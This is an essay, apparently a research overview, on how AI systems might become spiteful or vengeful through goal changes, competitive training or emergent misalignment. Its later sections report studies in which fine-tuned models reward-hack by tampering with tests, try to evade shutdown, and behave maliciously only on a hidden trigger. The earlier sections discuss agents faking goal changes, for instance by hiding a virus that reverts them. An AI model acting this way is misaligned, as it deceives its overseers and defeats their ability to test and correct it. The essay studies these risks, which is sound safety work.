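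This threshold is surprisingly high. Even if three in four Alices cannot be deterred, the policy costs the AI $45 on average, which is less than the $50 it loses when Alice is mean. But the AI will punish three Alices for every one it deters. Each punishment costs the two sides $50 in total, while each act of meanness it prevents would have cost them only $20, because Alice would have gained $30 of the $50 the AI lost. A policy can therefore be rational for the agent that adopts it even though it is very wasteful for the group as a whole.

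If the AI can recognise the Alices who can't be deterred, it gains nothing by punishing them and might try to spare them. But then every other Alice has a reason to look like one of them, and the exemption may destroy the deterrent.

The policy also has to be visible. If Alice cannot detect it, it cannot affect her choice, and an updateless agent that realised this would not punish her. DiGiovanni (2023) similarly argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that an agent gains a competitive advantage from being committed when others observe the commitment and treat the agent better as a result. An agent that never had the chance to influence anyone gains nothing by following a commitment it would have wanted to make. An agent that weighs acts by their consequences can get the same benefit by making the commitment when the opportunity comes. So even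 if readiness to carry out threats is useful, clever agents need not all become updateless.

### Adding revenge to one's own goals

An agent normally has good reason to keep its goals as they are. An AI that wants paperclips will judge any new goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and wanting something else would usually lead to fewer. Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will protect its goals for this reason. He allows three exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an agent in a conflict might add to its goals a desire for retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off. It would then reveal the change to possible attackers, who would stay away if they believed it.

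In the game with Alice, this could take only a little vengefulness. Punishing her costs the AI $10 and costs her $40, so the AI will do it if it values each dollar she loses at just over 25 cents (a spite *s* slightly above 0.25 in the earlier notation). It can restrict this spite to people who have played Mean. Alice sees the change and plays Nice, and the AI saves $50. The AI acquired the preference as a means to an end, but it now wants people who have played Mean to be worse off for its own sake. If Alice played Mean and then had an accident, the AI would count that as a gain, unlike the updateless agent.

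Omohundro regards this as an odd case. Miller and colleagues think there could be a vast number of situations in which an AI would benefit from changing its goals, most of which meet three conditions: the AI expects to do better by its old goals if it makes the change, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can observe its goals at least in part.

Miller and colleagues argue that an AI cannot always get the benefits of changing its goals by keeping them and behaving as the changed agent would. They give the example of a villain who has a brain scanner and will shoot anyone whose goals he dislikes. No behaviour will satisfy him, because he is reacting to the goals themselves. Alice is in a similar position if she can read the AI's code. Before she moves, a vengeful AI and a peaceful one both wait, so she cannot distinguish them by their behaviour.

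They expect smarter systems to understand these opportunities better, which would make an AI's goals depend partly on its intelligence. This conflicts only with the strong orthogonality thesis, because the weak one requires just one environment in which a given goal and level of intelligence can go together. An AI much more powerful than everyone else wouldn't need to impress anyone, so it could keep whatever goals it started with, peaceful or spiteful.

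The argument can also favour cooperation instead of revenge. Miller and colleagues describe agents that adopt part of each other's goals to form lasting alliances, and observe that anyone choosing an ally would prefer the candidate who cared most about its allies. An AI might also make itself want to keep promises. It has to pay Alice $35 each time a promise works, while a successful threat costs it nothing. But if Alice ignores the AI, a promise costs nothing, while a threat costs $10 on top of the original loss. Threats should therefore appeal most to an agent that is confident of being believed.

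### Why an agent might choose something other than revenge

Becoming vengeful is only one of several changes that could improve an agent's bargaining position, and some of the others work less well when everyone makes them. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one has changed its goals so that it can't bear to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20, but if both have made this change, neither gets anything.

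Whether the change is worth making depends on how common it is. Suppose that two unchanged agents split the money evenly, and let *q* now be the share of other agents that insist on $80. An agent that insists gets an average of 80(1 − *q*) dollars, and one that doesn't gets 20*q* + 50(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 0.6, and an agent does better by insisting when *q* is lower. But when *q* is 0.6, every agent averages only $32, instead of the $50 it would get if nobody insisted.

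A desire for revenge need not be this destructive. Two agents that want revenge only for unprovoked attacks can coexist indefinitely if they agree on what counts as an attack, but two agents that each regard anything less than $80 as an insult cannot. The damage therefore depends heavily on what the agent considers a wrong, and an agent that chose its grievances for their bargaining value would have some reason to choose demanding ones.

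An AI can also do better by pretending to change its goals than by changing them. If it convinces Alice that it wants revenge, it gets the full benefit of the threat, and if she plays Mean anyway, it can save the $10. Miller and colleagues expect other agents to realise this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. They mention one trick that would be especially hard to detect, in which an AI really does change its goals but first hides a virus that will later change them back.

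Becoming vengeful benefits the AI only if Alice can tell a real change from a fake one. If she is easy to fool, the AI will fake the change. If she suspects that every such claim is fake and cannot check, she will ignore even a real change, so the AI has no reason to make it. This complicates the expectation that transparency between AI systems will bring peace, because the ability to read each other's code, which would let two systems trust a treaty, would also make it worthwhile for one of them to become vengeful.

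An agent whose code is transparent could also commit to a threat by adopting a rule instead of a desire for revenge. DiGiovanni points out that agents can bind themselves through programs that read each other's code and respond to what they find, though he mostly discusses ways to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If Alice can read the AI's code well enough to recognise a new desire for revenge, she can presumably also recognise the rule "if Alice plays Mean, spend $10 to make her lose $40". The rule deters her just as well, and it can have an upper limit, an expiry date and an exception for accidents. An agent that really wants to hurt her will keep looking for ways to do so after such a rule would have expired.

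Changing its final goals also carries risks for the agent itself. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and each adopts half of the other's goal. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The paperclip maximiser has consented to each change and ends up hating the only thing it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by refusing any later change that its original goal would reject, but that might have made it a less trustworthy ally. An agent that had made itself want revenge could go wrong similarly by agreeing to later changes that made sense only because it wanted revenge.

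A preference would still serve better than a rule in some cases. Nobody can list every way of being cheated, and an agent that wants to hurt cheats will improvise when it meets a new kind of cheating. Some agents may also find it easier to change what they want than to build a mechanism they can't later switch off. But overall, deterrence is a much stronger reason to expect clever agents to be ready to carry out threats than to expect them to be vengeful, because they can get most of the benefit without spite.

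### Whether clever agents would refuse to give in

All of this assumes that threats work. Some people who write about advanced AI expect that they won't, because a sophisticated agent would refuse to respond to them. A blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone they know will never pay. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could make itself a poor target by publicly changing its goals so that it would hate giving in. If every agent refused to respond to threats, agents would gain little from being ready to carry them out and would have much less reason to become vengeful.

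A policy of ignoring threats needs a definition of a threat, and Miller and colleagues find it hard to give one. Someone who refuses to accept less than $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but someone who refuses to accept less than $50 does not, and neither does a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays. All three withhold something until they get what they ask for. The first differs mostly because the demand seems unfair, so the policy becomes one of rejecting unfair demands, and two agents may disagree about what is fair.

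DiGiovanni examines a version of the proposal in which an agent commits itself to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones, assuming that others will see this and adjust. He asks why they should, since the agent has deliberately avoided adjusting to them to keep them from exploiting it, and they may reason the same way. An agent that learns the other will refuse might lower its demand, but the other might equally learn of a high demand and become less willing to refuse it. Which one gives way depends on who commits first, and each has a reason to commit early.

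The proposal would succeed if all capable agents reasoned so similarly that each could count on the others to choose fairness whenever it did. DiGiovanni doubts this too. Two agents may accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model a negotiation, which evidence they notice and what they believed beforehand. Being updateless doesn't help, since two updateless agents that refuse to consider each other's demands are playing chicken again, and each will drive straight if it was confident enough in advance that the other would swerve.

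DiGiovanni discusses a more flexible scheme by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that receives an unfair offer proposes a series of settlements, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, instead of rejecting the offer and fighting. If both sides do this, they should reach a settlement without going to war, and neither gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness. But an agent may refuse to take part. He imagines a misaligned AI called Clippy that expects its opponent, Friendly, to back down if the alternative is a terrible war. Clippy thinks the scheme would make Friendly bolder by removing that danger, so it stays out. Friendly could promise to demand no more with the scheme than without it, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the scheme.

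DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because a wider range of opponents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. He objects to treating this as guaranteed. A commenter, interstice, replies that an agent might look at another's source code, see that it will reject a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni agrees that this is possible, but notes that an agent also has a reason not to insist on fairness with everyone if it thinks some opponents are already committed to high demands.

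Whether an agent does better by refusing blackmail depends on how many blackmailers will threaten it anyway. Suppose that giving in costs $20 and that a carried-out threat does $100 of damage. Most blackmailers threaten only agents that will pay, but a fraction *u* threaten everyone and always carry out the threat when refused. An agent that always pays loses $20 each time it meets a blackmailer. An agent that never pays loses $100 to the fraction *u* and nothing to the rest, which averages 100*u* dollars. Refusing is therefore better only if *u* is below a fifth.

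If an agent pays only the blackmailers who can't be deterred, it avoids the worst losses but rewards other blackmailers for becoming undeterrable, either by binding themselves to carry out their threats or by acquiring a real desire to do so. A few agents that are spiteful for some unrelated reason could therefore make readiness to carry out threats profitable for many that are not. A blackmailer that enjoys the damage more than it minds its own losses may not be making a threat in the ordinary sense, since it would have done the damage even if nobody had ever been willing to pay.

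## How competition can select for spite

Spite, or enjoyment of doing damage, can spread without anyone choosing it. If spiteful agents score higher than others, and developers or markets keep whatever scores highest, spite will become more common, even among agents that reason perfectly. An agent might also make itself spiteful on purpose to gain a bargaining advantage. Spiteful agents can make it advantageous for other agents to be ready to carry out threats.

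### How spite can raise an agent's score

Economists study this possibility with the indirect evolutionary approach. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) describes models in which individuals inherit preferences that determine their behavior, which in turn determines their evolutionary success. Each individual rationally pursues what it wants, but selection depends only on its material payoff, such as money, offspring or points. The approach therefore holds intelligence fixed and lets preferences change.

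Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, used the approach to ask when evolution would favour altruists over selfish agents. Bolle (2000), in remarks that add "And envy and malevolence?" to their title, and Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to spite. Two agents each choose how much of some activity to do, *x* and *y*, and their material payoffs are

x(ky + m − x) and y(kx + m − y).

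Here *m* measures how rewarding the activity is in itself, and *k* measures how each agent's activity affects the other. Suppose *m* is 1, *k* is −0.5, and the agents are two firms with similar products. If the first firm makes *x* units and the second makes *y*, the first earns 1 − *x* − 0.5*y* on each unit, so its profit per unit falls as either firm produces more.

A firm with spite *s* chooses the output that maximizes its own profit minus *s* times its rival's profit. It produces more than a selfish firm would, because each extra unit also hurts the rival. If the rival knows this, it produces less because the spiteful firm is supplying more of the market, and this reduction benefits the spiteful firm. With *s* = 0.2, the material payoffs are as follows.

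| Pairing | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Spiteful and selfish | 0.1607 | 0.1558 |
| Spiteful and spiteful | 0.1563 | 0.1563 |

A spiteful newcomer among selfish firms earns slightly more than they do, so spite spreads. Once every firm is spiteful, they all earn less than they did at the start. Selfishness can't return, because a selfish firm would now earn 0.1558 while the spiteful firms earn 0.1563. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which selection, rather than the players' choices, determines the strategies.

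Spite settles at 0.2 because, at that level, the profit a firm loses by producing one more unit equals the profit it gains from its rival's cut in output. Let *w* be the weight a firm puts on its rival's profit, so that a negative *w* means spite. One more unit from the first firm changes its rival's profit by *ky*. The firm expands until the change in its own profit plus *wky* is zero, so at that point another unit changes its own profit by −*wky*. If the rival responds by changing its output by *r*, the first firm's profit changes by a further *kxr*. Selection stops changing *w* when these two effects sum to zero. In a population of identical firms, *x* equals *y*, so this happens when *w* = *r*.

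The rival's best response has a slope of k(1 + w)/2. Setting *w* equal to this gives

w = k/(2 − k),

which is −0.2 when *k* is −0.5.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that some bias of this kind benefits its owner in almost every game. A small bias moves an agent only slightly away from its most profitable action, which barely reduces its profit, but its rivals' response can change that profit much more. For the two firms, a spite of 0.02 reduces its owner's profit by 0.000004 through overproduction and raises it by about 0.0001 because the rival produces less.

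The theorem also covers altruism, overconfidence and many other biases. Where a little spite helps, a little altruism generally hurts, and vice versa. Bester and Güth found that which one helps depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic substitutes or strategic complements. Actions are substitutes when more activity by one agent makes extra activity less worthwhile for the other, as with the two firms, and complements when it makes extra activity more worthwhile.

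Suppose *k* is +0.5, as it might be for two research teams that build on each other's results. The stable weight is then one-third, so each team cares about the other's success. Altruistic teams earn about 0.469 each, compared with 0.444 for selfish ones. More generally, this mechanism favours spite where rivals back down from an aggressive agent, and goodwill where they respond with aggression. Macé and colleagues therefore suggest that training on games like chicken could select for spite.

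Greater intelligence does not remove the competitive pressure toward spite. The firms already choose perfectly, given what they want, and a spiteful firm gains only because its rival is clever enough to see that it should retreat.

### Whether rivals can see the spite

The rival also has to know about the spite. If it assumes it faces an ordinary firm, it will keep producing its usual 0.4 units. The spiteful firm will produce 0.42 and earn 0.1596, less than the 0.1600 it would have earned without spite. Macé and colleagues cite a general result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) that evolution does not select for such preferences in these models if nobody can observe them. Partial knowledge may be enough, though. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which agents observe each other's preferences with some error, and the population still does not become purely payoff-maximising.

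*Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) studies agents that can sometimes deceive each other about their preferences, and finds that essentially only efficient outcomes can be stable. This is encouraging because spite tends to waste what the agents could have shared. For example, the two firms would earn the most together, about 0.167 each, if both limited their output to a third of a unit. Spiteful firms fall further short of this than selfish ones do.

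Freedom to choose partners also works against spite. In the market example, a selfish firm earns 0.1600 with another selfish firm and 0.1558 with a spiteful one, so it would avoid spiteful firms if it could. Spiteful firms would then have to deal with each other and earn 0.1563 each. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, find that when agents choose whom to deal with, the preferences that do well combine efficiency with a liking for partners of one's own kind.

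AI systems may be easier to predict than firms, because thousands of customers might use the same negotiating system, and anyone who bargained against it often would learn how it behaves. In training, a system gains from visible spite only if its rivals adjust before the developer records its score. If they play a fixed strategy throughout, the system will be penalised for overproducing and never rewarded by rivals cutting back.

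### Selection on who comes out ahead

Spite can spread even when nobody can see it. The hidden spiteful firm earned 0.1596 and its rival earned 0.1560, each less than it would have earned if both firms had been selfish. If only the higher earner of the two survives in the market, the spiteful firm will be the survivor.

Relative selection means choosing which agents to keep by how they score against each other. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) showed that evolution in a small population works partly this way. The usual theory assumes an infinite population, where hurting one competitor has no effect on the average. In a finite population, an agent can improve its relative position by raising its own payoff or by lowering its competitors' payoffs, and lowering theirs matters more as the population shrinks.

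When *n* agents all play against each other, an agent trying to beat the average maximises its own payoff minus the average payoff of the other *n* − 1. This is the same as having a spite of 1/(*n* − 1) towards each of them. This spite is 1 for two agents, about 0.11 for ten and about 0.01 for a hundred.

These levels of spite greatly shrink the bargaining range when agents are selected in small groups. In the model of war used earlier, two agents with the same spite *s* keep a fraction (1 − s)/(1 + s) of their original bargaining range. If selection in a group of *n* has given them a spite of 1/(n − 1), that fraction is (n − 2)/n. Two agents selected only on beating each other have no range left, two from a group of four keep half of it, and two from a group of a hundred keep 98 per cent.

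The effect also depends on how much of the population an agent can hurt. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, considers many separate markets in which firms compare themselves with firms in every market. Suppose the firms in the example compete in pairs, and hidden spite lowers a firm's profit by 0.0004 and its direct rival's by 0.004. With ten firms in total, the rival's loss lowers the average profit of the other nine by about 0.00044, so the spiteful firm earns more than that average. With twelve firms, the average falls by only about 0.00036, so the spiteful firm earns less than the average.

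Biologists use "spite" to describe behaviour, whatever the motive. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) give the biologist W. D. Hamilton's sense of the word as a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. The standard equation for evolution in games rules out such behaviour because it compares each type with the whole population. Morgan and Steiglitz propose a version in which selection depends on local outcomes.

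Hamilton also saw that harming others could spread an animal's genes if the victims were less closely related to it than the average member of the population. Some bacteria, for example, burst and release a toxin that kills competing strains but spares relatives that carry the gene for immunity. A bacterium doesn't want anything, so this is not spite in the sense of a final preference. But Macé and colleagues mention that AI training could have an analogue of relatedness. A training method that copied successful systems might favour those that spared their own copies and harmed the rest.

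### What relative selection does to conflict

Relative selection can keep agents in a conflict even when each could do better by giving way. *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations* (Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov, 2008) describes a game in which two players each have two options, which can be thought of as yielding and standing firm. They get 5 each if both yield and 2 each if both stand firm. If only one stands firm, it gets 6 and the other gets 3. These payoffs have the structure of the game of chicken. When both stand firm, either could raise its own payoff from 2 to 3 by yielding, but its rival would then get 6, so relative selection keeps both of them at 2.

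Relative selection can also make agents spend far more on fighting. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) analyses a contest in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. With one player on each side and a $100 prize, players who care only about their own money each spend $25 and gain $25 on average. Under relative selection, the paper's formula has each player spending $50, so their combined spending equals the prize.

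Konrad and Morath mainly study contests between groups. A member who fights harder hurts the other group but also benefits comrades who have contributed nothing, which lowers the fighter's standing relative to them. They find a range of stable combinations of altruism towards one's own group and spite towards the other. The more altruistic the members are, the less spite they need, since either motive makes them fight. These combinations can be stable even if no one can see anyone else's preferences. This result suggests that training AI systems in competing teams might produce spite towards other teams along with loyalty to their own, and that tests within a team could reveal only the loyalty.

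Taken literally, relative selection can favour absurd results. In one of Ireland's examples, a newcomer loses 1 and its direct rival loses 10, while two agents in a separate game each gain 2. The other three lose 2 on average, so the newcomer beats the average. Ireland doubts that the two successful agents would copy a bankrupt one, and considers adding the condition that a new strategy must at least break even to spread. In his model of competing firms, this condition prevents losses but still allows spite to drive profits to zero. An AI developer could impose a similar condition by checking whether a tournament's winner also did well by any other standard.

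### Training by tournament

Macé and colleagues worry about training that puts several systems in the same environment and keeps the one with the highest score. A system can then win by doing better or by making the others do worse. If hurting the others reliably raises its rank, training may give it a preference for hurting them.

Keeping only the top scorer can encourage risk-taking as well. Suppose a developer trains ten agents, and nine of them take a safe action worth 50 points. The tenth takes a gamble that pays 100 points 40 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth only 40 points on average, but it gives the tenth agent a 40 per cent chance of coming top, compared with 10 per cent if it had played safe. Once all ten gamble, an agent that switches back to the safe action comes top only when the other nine all fail, which happens about 1 per cent of the time. A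 developer who averaged each agent's score over many attempts would find that the safe agents were better.

Guse and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, relative selection leads to the same equilibria as ordinary self-interest, so it should not change how a system plays Go. But a system that wants to win at Go and a system that wants its opponent to lose will make the same moves, so the developer can't tell from their scores which of the two it has trained. The difference would appear only later, when the system could make a deal that benefited both sides. The first system might take the deal, while the second would see the other side's benefit as a reason against it.

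It is hard to say which preference a system would pick up. A system trained on board games may represent only the board, in which case it could not want to frustrate its opponent. Macé and colleagues say they would be more inclined to abandon this line of work if extensive training in games that mix conflict and cooperation did not lead neural networks to track whether other agents' preferences were satisfied. They also think such preferences are more likely to form when a system can directly observe what others want.

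A direct test would be to train two sets of systems in the same environment, selecting systems in one set by their own scores and in the other by their rank. Each system would then get a secret, final chance to pay to reduce a stranger's earnings. If the systems selected by rank paid more often, including in unfamiliar games, that would be good evidence that they had acquired a preference, not just a tactic for one game.

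Macé and colleagues suggest selecting systems on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills. Both changes should reduce the pressure from relative selection. But selecting on absolute performance does not protect against visible spite. The spiteful firm that made its rival retreat earned 0.1607 instead of 0.1600, so a developer who considered only each firm's own profit would still have chosen it.

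### Punishments that training never tests

Competition can also leave an agent with an unnoticed disposition to punish wrongdoing harshly. Suppose two agents trade repeatedly, each earns 3 points a round, and either could gain 2 extra points by cheating. They don't know when the trading will end. One policy is to refuse to trade for one round after the other agent cheats. Another, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to refuse forever. Either policy makes cheating unprofitable, so neither agent cheats, and each earns 300 points over 100 rounds.

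Macé and colleagues use the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting forever, to show how training might fail to remove excessively harsh punishments. When both players use it, neither defects first, so nobody carries out the punishment and its severity has no effect on the score. They add that a desire to hurt cheats might be simpler than calculating when punishment is useful, in which case training could favour the desire.

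The two policies produce different results after the first accident. If a corrupted file in round 10 looks like cheating, two agents with the mild policy will lose a round of trade and still earn about 297 points each. Two agents with a grim trigger will earn no more than 30 each. A developer could reveal the harsher policy by including such accidents in training, but only for the kinds of wrongdoing that the accidents resembled. Punishments for rarer or more serious wrongs would remain untested, and these may do the most damage.

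### Who does the selecting

Developers choose which AI systems to keep, but they also compete with each other. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that this competition will produce undesirable traits regardless of what individual developers want. AI systems vary, new systems inherit much from old ones, and the systems that give companies and armed forces an advantage will spread. He expects this process to favour selfish systems, which promote their own spread at the expense of others.

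The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development has more in common with domestication than with evolution in the wild. Breeders select for traits they want, such as docility in dogs. Customers likewise want obedient and unaggressive AI systems, so even a ruthless market might select for those traits. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems that reproduced without human supervision and competed with each other could become very dangerous.

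This dispute is mostly about selfishness, and selfish agents can still have good reason to settle. The analogy with domestication can support selection either against spite or for it, because people have bred animals to be docile but have also bred cocks to fight. Breeders choose traits that suit their purpose, and someone who sends an AI system to negotiate may want it to be aggressive towards the other side and docile towards its owner.

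Owners of firms face a similar choice when they hire managers. In a model by the economist John Vickers, which Ireland discusses, owners who want only profit can hire managers who also care about size or market share. Rival firms cut back when they face an aggressive manager, so each owner has a reason to hire one, and all the firms end up producing more than they would if the owners ran them. Ireland finds that relative selection generally favours even more aggressive managers. Heifetz and colleagues show that hiring a delegate with different preferences is an advantage in nearly all games, though in some the best delegate would be kinder than the employer.

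Each customer would like a negotiating system that makes the other side retreat. A developer whose systems negotiate on both sides has a reason not to provide one, because if all its customers had such systems, they would all do worse, as the two spiteful firms did. A developer that sold to only one side would not have to worry about what happened to the other.

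## How training on human data and flawed rewards could produce these traits

An AI system could also become spiteful without competing against anyone. Macé and colleagues suggest that a system trained to imitate people might copy their habit of retaliating even when it harms them, or conclude that people value retaliation. They also think training might generalise badly, so that what the system learns from one narrow task changes its behaviour almost everywhere.

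Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of example conversations in which an assistant behaves as the developers want. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. The last stage is usually reinforcement learning, which trains the model to score highly on tasks. The model learns by imitation mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, while preference training could teach it that people like to see wrongdoers suffer. A narrow lesson learned at any stage after pretraining can affect the model's behavior more broadly, and a flawed scoring rule in reinforcement learning can teach a bad lesson.

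### Copying people who retaliate

Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent on the records of 1,000 human buyers who faced the choice described earlier, to secretly spend $10 to remove $50 from a cheating seller's account or not. If 600 of them paid, an agent that imitates the records well will punish about 60 per cent of the time. A more capable agent will imitate the records more closely, so its greater ability is no reason to expect less retaliation.

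An agent that tries to work out what the buyers valued, assuming that the 600 knew what they were doing, will conclude that they would give up at least 20 cents to take a dollar from a cheat, a spite of 0.2 or more in the earlier notation. If the agent adopted this value, it would look for cheaper ways to hurt cheats, including some that no human buyer had tried.

However, some of the buyers in the same records may have paid because they wrongly expected to feel better. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert found that people make this mistake about punishing a cheat. An agent that understood people well might conclude that these buyers wanted to feel better and had chosen a poor method. Greater ability could therefore correct a mistaken inference about what people value, even though it would make a pure imitator copy their behavior more accurately.

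Macé and colleagues suggest telling the people who provide demonstrations how to behave in negotiations, and filtering the data a model will imitate. Both are practical for a thousand purchasing records. They are much harder for pretraining text, which includes feuds, war propaganda and, as Macé and colleagues note, religious doctrines that condemn sinners to eternal torment. But although a model must be able to write a convincing villain to predict such text, it won't necessarily behave like one when it talks to a customer.

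### How a narrow lesson spreads

The best evidence that a model can slip into such a character comes from experiments on emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts the rate of such answers at 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. The second figure is the better guide to how far the change spread, because those 48 questions were fixed in advance. In a later paper in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues reported rates as high as 50 per cent.

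The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was nearly the same, so the apparent intention behind it seems to have made the difference. The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. That model gave malicious answers only when the trigger appeared, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

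In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also produced it through reinforcement learning, using a grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

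A flawed scoring rule can also lead to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing the task properly, such as by tampering with the tests that check its code. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues wrote more than a thousand examples of reward hacking on harmless tasks such as writing poems and simple functions. After they fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on these examples, it produced fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown.

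That model imitated written examples of cheating instead of discovering the cheats itself, which makes the experiment less realistic. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. However, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites other work in which reward hacking during a developer's production training did lead to broad misalignment. So it seems that learning to cheat can make a model malicious but doesn't always do so.

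The training data need not show any misconduct. In a case study from the Center on Long-Term Risk, the examples only expressed unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture. GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on the questions from the original experiment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set of examples, including one in which the assistant's favourite music is out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. This result is hard to explain as practice at doing harm, because nobody in the examples does any harm.

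### Personas and directions for traits

Many researchers explain these results with personas, which are sets of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. Predicting text well requires inferring what kind of person wrote it. Someone who hides security holes in a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways, so training on that code makes the model more likely to write as an untrustworthy person would. Supplying faulty code for a class doesn't suggest that a teacher is untrustworthy. Odd tastes might suggest someone who enjoys being contrary, though this is more speculative.

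Some of the evidence comes from the long lists of numbers a model produces while it processes text. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found such directions in 2025. The method is to prompt a model to be evil and then to be harmless, average the numbers in each case, and subtract the harmless average from the evil one. Adding the difference while the model answers an ordinary question makes the answer more evil. For example, an evil persona asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet recommends keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty.

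According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Chen and colleagues also found that a model showed a trait more strongly when fine-tuning had moved it further along the matching one of these directions. They proposed checking training data against the directions before using it, which might catch a harmful dataset that looks innocent to a human reader.

Wang and colleagues decomposed GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening one feature, which they named the "toxic persona", made an ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of their reasoning models.

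These characters seem to come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected to such features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined saved versions of the model OLMo-3 and could already extract an "evil" direction after 0.22 per cent of its pretraining. The same direction still worked on the finished model. If this is right, a model can learn a malicious character by imitation during pretraining, and faulty generalisation from later narrow training can bring it out.

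The persona account may be too simple. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad example. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, as a consistent villain might. Others behaved just as harmfully but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. This shows that researchers can't always predict a misaligned model's other traits from one of them, though it doesn't refute the persona account, since a lying villain would also claim to be aligned.

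### Whether these studies measured spite

None of these experiments measured spite or vengefulness as defined here. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Advice to rob a bank counts as misaligned under this definition, although a bank robber may be motivated by money rather than spite.

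The usual test for "evil" comes closer. In the version in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a grader judges whether an answer seeks to harm people "out of malice and hatred". The test also mentions satisfaction at human pain, which resembles sadism. But the grader scores only what the model writes, and the model never has to give anything up to hurt someone. The test also doesn't compare how a model treats a cheat and an innocent person, which is needed to detect vengefulness. And it concerns malice towards people, whereas the conflicts at issue here may be between AI systems.

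These studies make it plausible that ordinary-looking training could produce a malicious model. Such a model might be spiteful in a negotiation, depending on whether spite develops along with its other malicious traits.

### Whether dark traits come in bundles

The Center on Long-Term Risk used to focus on measuring traits that could worsen conflict between AI systems. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* shifts the focus to how such traits arise and how to steer them, with more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. This is partly because the organisation now also considers AI systems that might create suffering for reasons unrelated to conflict.

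The organisation gives two main reasons for studying traits in bundles. First, some behaviour is hard to train directly because developers can't check it reliably or test it in every situation. If a trait that is easy to check usually accompanies one that isn't, training the first may influence the second. Second, the organisation thinks the character of a misaligned system matters a great deal, because a powerful system that doesn't care about people would be bad, but one that wants them to suffer could be much worse. In its *Summer Update 2026*, it announced that it was narrowing its work to malevolent personas.

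Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) also mentions unpublished work on whether reinforcement learning in zero-sum games generalises to spitefulness. This work would test the worry about competitive training much more directly than the studies of insecure code.

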